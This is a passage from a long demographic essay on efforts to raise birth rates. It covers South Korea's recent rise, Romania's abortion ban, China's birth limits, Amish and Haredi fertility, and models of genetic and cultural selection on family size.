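| More women aged 30 to 34 | +2,224 |
| Changes in the size of other age groups | −2,818 |
| Smaller share of women married | −8,532 |
| Other changes | +481 |
| Total | +8,499 |

South Korea had 1.66 million women in their early thirties in 2025, up from 1.51 million in 2020. Many of them were born between 1991 and 1995 to the baby-boom generation. This increase raised births only a little. As in Hungary, the size of a generation affects the number of births but not the TFR, so it can't explain the TFR's rise from 0.72 to 0.90. The effect on births also won't last long. Lee expects the number of women aged 30 to 34 to grow until at least 2030, but the women who will be in that age group then numbered only 1.56 million in 2025.

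The government's statistical ministry also credits a rise in marriages. Weddings increased from August 2022 to May 2023 and again from April 2024, as couples who had postponed them during the pandemic married. The share of women who are married still fell, as the table shows, because women reaching their thirties were less likely to be married than women of the same age a few years before. Newlyweds are especially likely to have a first baby soon, so an increase in weddings can raise births per married woman even while the married share falls. Much of the 14,465 in the first row probably comes from this increase.

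If so, part of the recovery will end when the couples who waited have had their children. South Korea's TFR will probably be about 0.90 in 2026, which is only a return to the already extremely low level of 2019, when it was 0.92. But the rate had been falling steeply, from 1.24 four years earlier, and a simple recovery from the pandemic would more likely have returned it to that downward path, well below where it is now.

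Most of the births South Korea added in 2025 were to older women having children they had postponed. Women aged 35 to 39 accounted for 9,109 of the 16,292 additional births. Younger women continued to wait. Those aged 25 to 29 had 21.3 births per 1,000, barely more than the year before and a third of the 2015 rate.

The ministry reports more positive attitudes to having children. The rise in births outside marriage offers some support for this, because a wave of weddings can't directly explain it. These births rose by 2,679 in 2024, equivalent to almost a third of the net increase in all births. Some of the parents may have been couples who hadn't registered their marriage yet.

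The evidence that government policy contributed is weaker. The ministry lists policy among the causes, but Lee's method can't separate its effect from that of changed attitudes or a better moment to marry.

Marriages fell in August and September 2026. Couples registered 16,299 in September, 11.7 percent fewer than a year earlier. The ministry says couples waited because of the Chuseok holiday and because the government had announced financial support for newlyweds starting in 2027. If this is correct, registrations should jump early in 2027. If they don't, births may begin to fall around 2028, since they follow marriages by about two years.

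Even a TFR of 0.90 is only 43 percent of replacement level. If it lasted, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before, not counting immigration. Deaths exceeded births by 4,705 in September, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026).

### Japan and Singapore

Japan has had a much smaller rise. Births to Japanese nationals grew by 0.4 percent in the first half of 2026, to 320,458, the first increase for those months in 11 years. Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026) links the increase partly to a recovery in marriages in 2024 and 2025. The total for 2025 was a record low of 671,236. In 2023, Japan's population institute had not expected births to fall below 680,000 until around 2040. Experts say it is too early to credit government policy for the increase, according to CNA's *Japan is spending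 billions to encourage people to have babies* (2026).

In 2026 Singapore introduced a national programme devoted entirely to its very low birth rate. Mann (2026), in *Singapore is scrambling to stabilize birthrates*, notes that some demographers think ideas from it could help American parents. Babies conceived after the report appeared at the end of August would not be born until about the end of May 2027, so birth figures can't yet show whether the programme works.

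### What completed fertility would have to show

*Between two worlds* (Szabó and Makay, 2026) uses six censuses to provide a baseline for Hungary's completed fertility. Women born in the 1960s had about 1.9 children on average, and those born between 1970 and 1982 had 1.66. The share without children rose from 9.6 to 16.9 percent, and fewer women went on to have a second child. The younger group had passed most of their childbearing years before the housing subsidies and the baby loan existed.

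Women born around 1985 to 1995 were the right age to use these benefits, and they will turn 45 between 2030 and 2040. For the policies to count as a correction to replacement level, these women would have to average about 2.1 children, which now looks very unlikely. An average of 1.66 or more would mean the long decline had stopped. Even an average of 1.55 could be a partial success if the average fell further among similar women in neighbouring countries. If Hungarian women did no better than those women, the policies would have failed to increase the number of children, although they might still have made parents better off.

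Szabo also made such a comparison within Hungary, between families who stood to gain more from the 2011 family tax break and those who stood to gain less. As a control, Szabo made the same comparison among women already too old to have another child. The outcome was completed fertility, so births that merely came earlier would not count as an effect.

Lee's South Korean birth rates allow a rough early test. The table below gives births per 1,000 women in a year when each group was passing through each age range. Adding a group's three rates, multiplying by the five years in each range and dividing by 1,000 gives the approximate number of children per woman from ages 25 to 39.

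| Women born in | Rate at 25–29 | Rate at 30–34 | Rate at 35–39 | Children per woman, ages 25–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 63.1 (2015) | 78.9 (2020) | 52.0 (2025) | 0.97 |
| 1991–1995 | 30.6 (2020) | 73.2 (2025) | 90 needed (2030) | 0.97 |

The women behind the current recovery had about 0.52 children each between 25 and 34, compared with 0.71 for the group born five years earlier. To catch up with that group, they would need about 90 births per 1,000 women a year in their late thirties. The rate at those ages was 52.0 in 2025, after its largest increase in a decade. If the rate stayed at that level, these women would have about 0.78 children each between 25 and 39, and completed fertility would have kept falling while the total fertility rate rose.

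## What happened when states used compulsion?

Couples in Hungary and South Korea could decline their governments' incentives, but in 1966 Romania's communist government banned most abortions, then the main way people limited family size. The total fertility rate (TFR) nearly doubled within a year, far more than any programme of payments has achieved. It then fell for most of the next sixteen years, even though the ban remained in force. China used compulsion to prevent births, but for the past decade it has been trying to increase them.

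### Decree 770

Romania had allowed abortion on request since 1957. An abortion cost the equivalent of two or three dollars, according to Dumănescu and Bolovan in *Family and Population Reproduction During Communism*. Contraceptives were hard to find, so couples mostly relied on withdrawal or counting days, and women ended many of the resulting pregnancies. By the mid-1960s, women were having about 1.1 million abortions a year, according to Horga, Gerdts and Potts (2013), or roughly four for every live birth.

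Nicolae Ceauşescu, who had come to power the year before, issued Decree 770 without warning in October 1966. It banned abortion except for women over 45, women who already had four children, victims of rape or incest, and some medical cases. The government also stopped importing contraceptives. It offered mothers money too, but Pop-Eleches (2009), in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*, considers the sums too small to have mattered. The monthly child allowance, for example, rose by $3.

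Births jumped from 273,678 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967, and the total fertility rate from 1.90 to 3.67, according to *Romania* (Mureşan, Hărăguş and colleagues, 2008). Couples had counted on abortion if other methods failed, and women already pregnant that autumn had no time to adjust. Even so, the increase of 254,000 births was less than a quarter of the previous number of abortions. This is partly because a woman can conceive again within weeks of an abortion, so several abortions may take the place of one birth. Some couples had probably also begun to take more care to avoid pregnancy.

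### How people adapted

The total fertility rate had fallen to 2.90 by 1970 and to 2.44 by 1973. *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Child Health Outcomes and Abandonment* (Mitrut and Wolff, 2011) attributes the decline up to 1985 mainly to illegal abortions. Other women used the exemptions, which allowed a mother of four to end later pregnancies legally. Dumănescu and Bolovan think some women therefore had four children quickly and then stopped. The average age of mothers at childbirth fell from 26.9 in 1968 to 25.0 in 1983. By March 1984, Romania had 1.3 legal abortions for every live birth.

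The government responded by watching people more closely. From 1974, a police representative and a prosecutor had to be present when medical boards decided whether a woman could have an abortion. Women of childbearing age had to undergo monthly gynaecological examinations at workplaces and schools, and those without children paid a "celibacy tax" of up to 10 percent of their salaries, as Mitrut and Wolff describe. Informants, usually medical workers or students, spied on women's pregnancies, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The state security police investigated suspected abortions, and the women and medical staff involved could go to prison.

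In 1984 Ceauşescu demanded stricter enforcement, and in December 1985 he raised the number of children a woman needed for an exemption from four to five. He also formally banned the import and use of contraceptives. The TFR rose 16 percent, from 2.07 in 1983 to 2.40 in 1986, compared with a 93 percent rise in 1967. By 1989 it had fallen to 2.20.

Recorded abortions fell by more than half after the new measures, but births rose only slightly. Dumănescu and Bolovan calculate that about a quarter of a million pregnancies a year disappeared from the statistics. They think most of these pregnancies never occurred, because women in the 1980s were better educated and more urban than women in 1966 and had become better at preventing pregnancy. But illegal abortions would also be missing from the statistics, and the number of women dying from them suggests they were common.

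### Deaths and abandoned children

In 1966, when Romania restricted abortion by decree, Romanian women were about as likely to die from pregnancy or childbirth as women in neighbouring countries. By 1989 Romania had 170 such deaths per 100,000 live births, the highest rate in Europe. *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* (Benson, Andersen and Samandari 2011) attributes 87 percent of them to abortion complications, which amounts to nearly 550 women that year. Human Rights Watch estimates that abortion complications killed roughly 10,000 women and girls while the decree was in force, and some experts think the number was much higher. Within a year of the decree's repeal, the rate of abortion deaths fell from 148 to 58 per 100,000 live births, and by 2006 it was 5.

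Parents also left children in state institutions. Mitrut and Wolff quote a common justification from families: "The State wanted them, the State should raise them." *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) cites unofficial estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 children abandoned or institutionalized over the period. The institutions were dirty and badly understaffed, and many of the children developed disabilities or infectious diseases.

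The abortion ban was only one cause of child abandonment. Mitrut and Wolff used a 1997 census of institutionalized children, which showed that about two thirds were still in contact with their families. Many of these families had placed a child temporarily because they were poor. Comparing children born just before and just after legal abortion began to affect births, Mitrut and Wolff found that abandonment fell by only about 4 children per 10,000 births. This is probably an underestimate, since the census missed children who had died or been adopted. The comparison also can't measure how much two decades of the ban had contributed to the poverty of large families.

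Most children born because of the abortion ban grew up at home. *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) found that children born just after the ban went further in school, on average, than those born just before it. Educated women in cities had used abortion most, so more of the children born after the ban had educated mothers. But these children did worse at school and at work than children from similar backgrounds born before the ban.

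### What repeal revealed

Romania's new government legalized abortion in late December 1989, just after communism collapsed. Births then fell sharply, but either the new law or economic hardship could have been the cause. Pop-Eleches used the timing to separate the two. Abortion was legal only in the first three months of pregnancy, so the law could not noticeably reduce births until about July 1990. Monthly births were steady until June and then dropped abruptly by about 30 percent. In former communist countries where abortion had been available all along, births fell gradually.

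Pop-Eleches also compared Romania with neighbouring Moldova, where most people are ethnically Romanian and abortion had stayed legal. Among less educated women in their early twenties, the yearly chance of giving birth fell by 7 percentage points in Romania, about 4 points more than in Moldova. By this comparison, repeal accounts for only a little over half of the fall, though the estimate is imprecise and Moldova's economy shrank much more than Romania's. The sudden drop in July suggests that repeal accounts for a larger share.

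The table gives the lifetime totals per woman implied by each period's rates. The data come from a 1993 survey that Pop-Eleches used, which asked about both legal and illegal abortions.

| Women's education | Births, 1988–89 | Births, 1991–92 | Abortions, 1988–89 | Abortions, 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 3.22 | 2.10 | 1.54 | 4.40 |
| Secondary | 1.93 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 3.15 |
| University | 1.41 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2.63 |
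| All women | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 3.42 |

The same survey makes it possible to estimate how far people had offset the ban by avoiding pregnancy, since

births per woman = pregnancies per woman × share of pregnancies that end in a birth.

Under the ban, women had 3.64 pregnancies each and 58% ended in birth, which gives 2.10 births per woman. After repeal, they had 5.16 pregnancies each and 28% ended in birth, which gives 1.47. If women under the ban had become pregnant as often as they did after repeal, they would have had about 3.0 births each. The ban would then have added 1.5 births per woman, but women prevented more than half of these by avoiding pregnancy. This somewhat overstates how much they avoided pregnancy, because a woman can conceive again sooner after an abortion than after a birth, which raised the number of pregnancies after repeal.

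Romanians still had not fully adapted to the ban. Women born around 1950, who spent nearly all their fertile years under it, had about 0.4 more children than women born around 1930. Pop-Eleches compared this with the trend in Hungary and estimated that the ban raised completed fertility by about 0.5 children, or 25 percent. Hungary is an imperfect comparison because it also restricted abortion, though more mildly, in 1974. Hajdu and Hajdu (2020) report that births there rose from 156,224 to 186,288 in a year. If some of that increase lasted, the Romanian estimate is slightly too low.

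The ban kept average completed fertility above 2.1 for women born as late as 1960. Judged only by the number of births, it did more than most of the payments that governments have tried. Dumănescu and Bolovan judge it a failure because by the end fertility was close to its level before 1966, but a better comparison is with the births that would have occurred without the ban. The fall in fertility in 1990 indicates that the ban was still preventing many women from having the smaller families they wanted.

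Compulsion did not make people want larger families. Romania had about a million abortions in 1990, and its total fertility rate fell to 1.34 by 1995. Women then gradually replaced abortion with contraception. Benson and colleagues report that use of modern contraceptives rose from 13.9 percent in 1993 to 38.2 percent in 2004, while the fertility rate stayed near 1.3.

### China's limits on births

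China's total fertility rate fell from about 5.8 births per woman in 1970 to 2.7 in 1979, while officials pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. In 1980 the government began restricting most couples to one child. Officials fined couples who broke the rule and forced many women to have abortions or sterilizations. Doctors performed around 20 million sterilizations in 1983.

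Many rural families wanted more children, especially a son. Some hid births from officials, and others used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having a daughter. By 2010, China had about 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. From the mid-1980s, many provinces let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. Even with such exceptions, the total fertility rate would have been about 1.5 if everyone had obeyed the rules. The actual rate stayed well above 2 throughout the 1980s and fell below replacement only in the early 1990s.

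The Chinese government credits its birth limits with preventing 400 million births. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai, who study Chinese society and population, reject this figure. They point out that most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child rule, and that fertility also dropped steeply in other developing countries without such a rule. The demographer Daniel Goodkind, however, estimated that birth restrictions had made China's population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. To project the population without restrictions, he used fertility trends in other countries, including a group that critics of the official figure had chosen.

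Goodkind's estimate covers restrictions from 1971 onward, and the campaign of the 1970s was itself often coercive. The fall in fertility before the one-child rule is therefore good evidence that the rule didn't cause most of the decline, but weak evidence that compulsion had no effect. The limits probably made births fall sooner than they otherwise would have. They were not necessary for very low fertility, since South Korea's rate has fallen below 1 child per woman without a one-child rule.

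### Lifting the limit

In late 2013 China began to allow couples a second child if either parent was an only child. About 11 million couples qualified, but fewer than 2 million had applied by October 2015, when the government announced a general two-child limit. In 2016, the new limit's first year, births rose by about 1.3 million to 17.9 million, according to figures published at the time. They then fell every year through 2023, even though the government raised the limit to three children in 2021. Births rose slightly in 2024, then fell again.

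China had 7.92 million births in 2025, 17 percent fewer than the year before and less than half the 2016 number. It has fewer women in their twenties than a decade ago, partly because of the earlier birth limits, and marriages fell by a fifth in 2024. But smaller generations can't explain the low total fertility rate, which is around 1.0 births per woman.

China's government has started paying parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. Over three years this comes to about 11 percent of GDP per person. Based on the average effect Lyman Stone calculated from studies of other countries, such a payment would raise births by about 3 percent, or a little over 200,000 a year. In January 2026 China also began charging value-added tax on condoms and contraceptive pills, which it had exempted for three decades. The tax is far too small to stop anyone from avoiding a pregnancy.

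### Is it easier to lower births than to raise them?

Expanding access to birth control can change fertility about as much as restricting it. The economist Grant Miller found that the spread of family planning clinics in Colombia led women to have about half a child fewer over their lives. Romania's ban led women to have about half a child more. But the Colombian clinics needed no police or informants, because they gave women something they wanted.

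Governments and aid organizations also struggle to lower births when people don't want smaller families or can already limit them. *Contraceptive Access and Fertility* (2014) reports a randomized trial in Lusaka, Zambia, that gave women vouchers for free, long-acting contraceptives. These women were more likely to use contraception than women without vouchers, but had just as many births. Even in Colombia, the clinics explained only about 10 percent of the national decline. In rural China, where many couples wanted another child, the state resorted to mass sterilization and still had to relax its limit on births.

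The difference depends largely on what people want. In recent decades, education, paid work and city life have given people more reasons to have few children, and a policy that lowers births works with those reasons. Practical differences matter too. A single operation can permanently prevent a woman from having children, whereas a state that wants more births has to stop people from avoiding pregnancy year after year. The children also have to be raised, and although Romania could force many women to give birth, it could not make their families able or willing to care for every child.

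If pressure blocks a behaviour but leaves the wish behind it unchanged, people will look for other ways to get what they want. As they find them, the pressure's effect will shrink and the authorities will need more enforcement to maintain it. Much of the effect will disappear when enforcement ends. Romania fits this pattern well, except that the effect never shrank to nothing, because many women, especially those with little education, could not find a safe way around the ban.

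China is a less clear case. Births recovered only slightly and briefly after the limits were lifted, so by 2016 most couples must have wanted few children or felt unable to have more. They may have come to this view for economic reasons, as people did elsewhere, or because a generation of one-child families had changed what they considered normal. If the second explanation is right, compulsion can change what people want, but perhaps only when other pressures favor the same change. More than two decades of compulsion in Romania did not create a lasting preference for large families.

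Romania's methods would probably raise fertility less if a government tried them today. University-educated Romanian women would have had only 1.41 children each at the birth rates of 1988 and 1989, when enforcement was strictest. Young women in most low-fertility countries now have more schooling than Romanian women had then, and know more about how to avoid pregnancy.

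## Can religious communities and selection bring large families back?

Amish women have nearly three times as many children as Romanian women had in the last years of Decree 770, without any government forcing them to. The Amish are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy and keep much of modern technology out of their homes. In an interview with Penn State, the researcher Cory Anderson puts the average at 6.1 children per woman, or 7.2 for women who marry. The Amish are hard to identify in national surveys, so *Amish fertility in the United States*, by Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, checks a large government survey against a database built from Amish registries. Both give a total fertility rate (TFR) of just over six.

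Most of these children stay Amish. Anderson estimates the group's retention, the share of its children who stay as adults, at about 85 percent. Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies in Pennsylvania, told WYSU (2024) that it is nearly 90 percent. By then the Amish population of the United States had doubled since 2000, to about 378,000, and The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports that it has since passed 400,000. These totals cover only the stricter churches. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2026* (2026) leaves out groups that drive cars, so a large family that joins one is no longer counted.

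The Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, are more numerous. About 1.4 million live in Israel, where they make up roughly 14 percent of the population. Haredi women there had about 6.4 children each in the early 2020s, compared with around 2.5 for other Jewish women. Their retention is probably also around 85 percent, but it is harder to measure because some people become Haredi as adults and surveys define the group differently.

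### How the communities keep their norms

Both groups limit what their children learn from outsiders. Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Haredi children attend separate schools, where many boys study religious texts and learn little mathematics or English. Many Haredi families also avoid television and use phones that block most of the internet. In the earlier model of two competing norms, these limits would mean a low value of *b*, the pull of small families on young people. Colleran describes a more detailed model by Fogarty and colleagues, which predicts that a small-family norm won't spread where people learn little from their peers.

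People in both groups usually marry in their early twenties, and marriage helps keep them in the community. The Amish baptise people as adults and marry only baptised members, so a young man who wants to marry his Amish girlfriend must first commit to the church for life. If he later leaves, his family may shun him. A Haredi man who leaves may also lose his family's support, and he will look for work with few of the qualifications employers want.

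Parents of large families also have a respected place in the community. Samson Wasao and colleagues found that Amish church leaders in Ohio had more children than other members. This is the opposite of Boyd and Richerson's account, in which admired people have small families. But a congregation may prefer to nominate established fathers as leaders, so the large family may come before the status.

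Researchers can't easily tell which of these practices matters most, because the communities adopt them together. The American Spectator cites a study that found modest signs overall that speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the dialect of the Amish, limited births from their late thirties, but no signs among those who lived on farms without a phone. Phones may have brought in new ideas, but the strictest families are also the most likely to refuse a phone. Living among other Amish people has no simple effect either. Shetler and Anderson suggest that place and religious identity influence fertility in several ways, even inside a high-fertility settlement.

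The Haredi case weakens the common explanation that fertility is low because women have jobs. Around four in five Haredi women in Israel work, many to support husbands who study religious texts full time. Their families also receive public money, and Israel's cuts to child allowances reduced births. But most other Israeli parents receive the same allowances and have far fewer children, so the money can't explain the difference.

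### A patriarch's promise and a Soviet benefit

Few people would accept Amish or Haredi rules, but a religious leader might influence births in a much more open society. In late 2007 Ilia II, the Patriarch of the Georgian Orthodox Church, promised to baptise and become godfather to every third or later child of a married Orthodox couple. He regularly ranked in polls as the most trusted person in Georgia. He held mass baptisms several times a year and gained tens of thousands of godchildren.

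Georgian births rose sharply over the next two years, especially births of third and later children. This is the pattern we would expect if the promise mattered, since it applied only to those children. But births had already begun to recover from their collapse in the 1990s, the economy had been growing fast, and heavy emigration had made the country's population records unreliable. The promise probably contributed to the increase, but it is unclear how much. Georgia's TFR has since fallen back below replacement level, so the effect was either temporary or too small to offset whatever else was lowering births.

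The economists Elizabeth Brainerd and Olga Malkova studied a case in which religion and money together raised births. In 1982 the Soviet government began giving mothers in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania a cash payment at birth, 18 months of job protection and, until the baby's first birthday, a monthly allowance worth a quarter of the average woman's wage. Brainerd and Malkova compared births there with births in similar Eastern European countries that had not expanded their benefits. They report in IZA World of Labor that women aged 18 to 33 who had grown up in religious homes became 24 percent more likely to have a child, while women from non-religious homes did not respond.

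In most countries, religious and secular women also differ in schooling, work and income, any of which could affect how they respond to a payment. Brainerd and Malkova argue that Soviet rule had largely removed these differences, which makes religious upbringing the more likely cause. That upbringing may have left women already wanting another child, so they only needed the benefit to afford one. But the 24 percent figure describes the chance of having a child, and some of these women may have had their children earlier rather than had more.

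If the result holds elsewhere, payments will become less effective as societies become less religious. For example, if only women with a religious upbringing respond, and their births rise by 24 percent, total births rise by 12 percent when these women account for half of all births but by only 2.4 percent when they account for a tenth. Secular women in other countries responded to money, so the Baltic result can't be a general rule, but it could help explain why similar benefits have had such different effects.

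### Retention arithmetic

A community with large families can still shrink if too many of its children leave. Write *F* for the number of children per woman and *p* for retention. With replacement level at 2.1, and ignoring people who join from outside, each generation is

*R* = *F* × *p* / 2.1

times as large as the one before. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, give the same rule in a slightly different form. The group grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

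| Group | Children per woman | Retention | Next generation compared with this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish today | 6.1 | 85% | 2.47 times as large |
| Hypothetical group A | 3.0 | 85% | 1.21 times as large |
| Hypothetical group B | 3.0 | 70% | the same size |
| Hypothetical group C | 3.0 | 60% | 0.86 times as large |
| Hypothetical group D | 2.4 | 85% | 0.97 times as large |

If an Amish generation lasts about 28 years, growth of 2.47 times per generation doubles the population about every 21 years, close to the Young Center's estimate of about 20 years. The population would still grow with much lower retention or fertility. At 6.1 children per woman, it would stop growing only if almost two thirds of children left, and at 85 percent retention, only if fertility fell to about 2.5.

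Even so, the Amish are too few to change the national fertility rate soon. At their present pace of growth, there would be about 10 million of them in a hundred years. In a country of 340 million where everyone else averaged 1.6 children per woman, they would raise the national rate only to about 1.7. In Israel, the Haredim are already numerous enough to raise the national rate, which at almost 2.9 is by far the highest in the rich world. But other Jewish women in Israel also have more than 2.1 children on average, so the Haredim are only part of the reason.

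After the first century, the forecast depends mostly on whether fertility inside the group stays high. At the present growth rate, 400,000 Amish would become about 220 million in seven generations, or about 200 years. If family size fell by 10 percent with each generation, they would number only about 24 million by then and would peak at around 31 million two generations later.

A decline of that size is realistic. In Wasao's Ohio study, which repeated an earlier one, the average number of children had fallen from 5.3 to 4.85, partly because fewer families were farming. According to Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), the Amish of Geauga, also in Ohio, have their own records showing that women born in the first half of the twentieth century had more than seven children on average and those born later had fewer. The rate among Haredi women in Israel has dropped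 by roughly 15 percent in two decades, from about 7.5 children in the early 2000s.

Retention, by contrast, has risen. The American Spectator cites a case study in which the share of children who stayed Amish rose from the upper 70s in the 1930s to 90 percent in 2000. This may be because the people least suited to Amish life left, taking with them whatever habits or genes had inclined them to leave. A comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* suggests that the Amish may therefore have become better at conforming rather than keener on children. If so, they have large families because their community expects it, and they could all start having smaller ones if that expectation changed.

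The comment mentions two changes that could have this effect: more expensive farmland, which Amish families in Lancaster County already face, and a law that kept Amish children in school until 16. Farmland is more likely to become expensive as the Amish population grows. If the Amish became a majority while still leaving school at 14, they also could not rely on their neighbours for advanced medicine, engineering and national defence, as a small minority can. The Haredim face a similar problem, since their men's years of study depend partly on taxes that other Israelis pay. Either group would probably have to become less separate long before it became a majority, and would then lose some of what keeps its families large.

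### Will larger families inherit the future?

Amish growth is an extreme case of a more general process. People from large families tend to have somewhat larger families themselves, and large families contribute more people to the next generation. Some researchers conclude that fertility must eventually recover, even without policies to raise it.

Collins and Page (2018) turned this argument into a forecast in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They relied on the heritability of family size, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. If identical twins resemble each other in family size more than fraternal twins do, genes are probably part of the reason. Estimates from low-fertility countries are generally between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

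Their model replaces the United Nations' assumption that fertility in low-fertility countries settles around a long-term average. It uses the breeder's equation, which farmers and geneticists use to predict how a trait will change under selection:

change in fertility per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*).

Here *h*² is heritability, *f* is the average number of children per family, and *θ* is the number of children in the average child's family. *f* and *θ* differ because large families contain more children. If one couple has one child and another has three, *f* is 2. But three of the four children grow up in the larger family, so *θ* is 2.5.

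Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. *θ* is then always one more than *f*, which simplifies the equation. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman in each 30-year generation, or 0.1 per decade, whatever its starting level. By the end of the century, the model projects a fertility rate of 2.46 instead of 1.83 for Europe and 2.67 instead of 1.85 for North America. The world's rate falls to 2.21 instead of 1.82.

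The forecast has been inaccurate so far. The United Nations put the world's fertility rate at 2.2 in 2024, about where Collins and Page expected it to be in 2100. They forecast that the US rate would rise by 0.1 a decade, but it has fallen from almost 1.9 in 2012 to 1.6. An earlier paper, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012), proposed that a recent rise in rich countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility, but the rise soon ended.

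Family size could still be heritable despite these failures. Collins and Page assumed that no new way of life would reduce births, but said that one plausibly could. Selection may have been raising fertility a little while something else lowered it much more. *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, from the Institute for Family Studies, calls their result plausible but "permeated with strong assumptions".

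Collins and Page's most doubtful assumption is that heritability stays at 0.3 and that the same traits keep producing large families. They themselves cite Danish twin research in which the heritability of women's fertility rose from close to zero before the demographic transition to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. Genes that once led to many children by encouraging early marriage, for example, may have little effect when hardly anyone marries early. A trait has to keep its effect for several generations before selection can change a population much.

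The link between parents' and children's family sizes has not followed one trend either. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France it was twice as strong among women born in the late 1920s as among those born in the 1960s. In other rich countries, it has mostly held steady or strengthened. In 40 developing countries, Vogl found that the link strengthened late in the fertility transition, which pushed average fertility up as it approached replacement. But according to Arenberg and colleagues, Vogl's results also show that this effect has historically been small.

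### A race between selection and new ways of life

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled the process with culture instead of genes. People in the model inherit a preference from their parents and pick up a way of life from those around them. Colleran explains that 80 percent start with a preference for small families, but at first there is no small-family way of life for them to adopt. Once one appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. The minority who prefer large families keep having them and pass the preference on, so over many generations they become the majority and births recover.

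In a second version, people can hold several preferences that affect fertility, and new ways of life keep appearing. Someone whose parents resisted the appeal of a long career may not resist the next alternative to having children. Descendants of people who preferred large families therefore keep switching to small ones, and fertility can stay low indefinitely. Kolk and colleagues conclude that fertility will rise unless new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

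Arenberg and colleagues show that fertility can stay low without any such novelty. In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and women in the low-fertility group have 0.33. The high-fertility group keeps 80 percent of the daughters born into it and attracts 25 percent of those born into the other group. Parents and children would resemble each other closely in this society, and one group has above-replacement fertility, yet the population shrinks. A hundred high-fertility women have 120 daughters, but only 96 stay, and too few women join from the shrinking low-fertility group to make up the difference. In the long run, both groups decline by about 1.3 percent a generation.

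So a correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes isn't enough to answer the question. The answer depends on whether *R* stays above 1 in at least one large or lasting group. For most groups it probably won't, because their fertility is falling too. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and found that fertility fell in every group.

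Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. Unlike the Amish, ordinary churchgoing families send their children to the same schools and universities as everyone else, and they don't have enough children, or keep enough of them in the faith, to reverse a national decline.

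The Amish and Haredim meet the condition today, and Arenberg and colleagues accept that such groups could restore population growth. This makes a permanent worldwide decline less likely than the trends of average populations suggest. But a recovery that depended on these groups would take centuries, and their fertility would have to stay high while nearly everything about their position in society changed.

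### How fast is genetic selection?

Collins and Page inferred the speed of selection from family resemblance. DNA allows a more direct measurement, but only when researchers partly understand a trait's genetics. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants on a trait. Their score only weakly predicts how long people stay in education, explaining less than 4 percent of the differences in schooling among Icelanders.

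Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children on average for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women with scores one standard deviation higher also had their first child about seven months later. The link between scores and family size remained when Kong and colleagues compared women with the same amount of schooling, so time spent in education explains only part of it.

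As a result, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component, most of which the score misses, may be falling nearly three times as fast. They call this substantial on an evolutionary timescale, but at 0.010 per decade, the score would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. Changes in people's surroundings can easily hide such a slow decline. They estimate that the full genetic decline might lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade, while average IQ test scores rose by about 3 points per decade in the mid-twentieth century.

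Their figures also give a rough idea of how much this selection raises births. If the full component falls by 0.028 standard deviations per decade, and each additional standard deviation means about 0.24 fewer children per woman (the measured 0.084, scaled up in the same way), fertility rises by about 0.007 children per woman per decade. That is about a fifteenth of the rise Collins and Page predict. Many other traits affect family size, so total selection could be considerably faster. But selection on the best-studied of these traits is far too slow to offset the recent fall in births.

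Selection also doesn't necessarily favour people who want children. In Iceland, the whole effect came from births to very young parents. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger, women with high and low scores had equal numbers of children. Selection there may have favoured early or unplanned births, and it would weaken if such births became rare.

Studies elsewhere also find slow change. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in Britain. Several shifted by around 5 percent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or the choice of volunteers could explain some of this. The direction of change also varies. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that variants linked to longer schooling became more common over thousands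 of years, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. According to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, studies of several countries find that more education goes with fewer children for one sex and more for the other. Selection still acts on people, but the traits it favours depend on how they live, which now changes much faster than their genes.

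### Has cultural selection become weaker?

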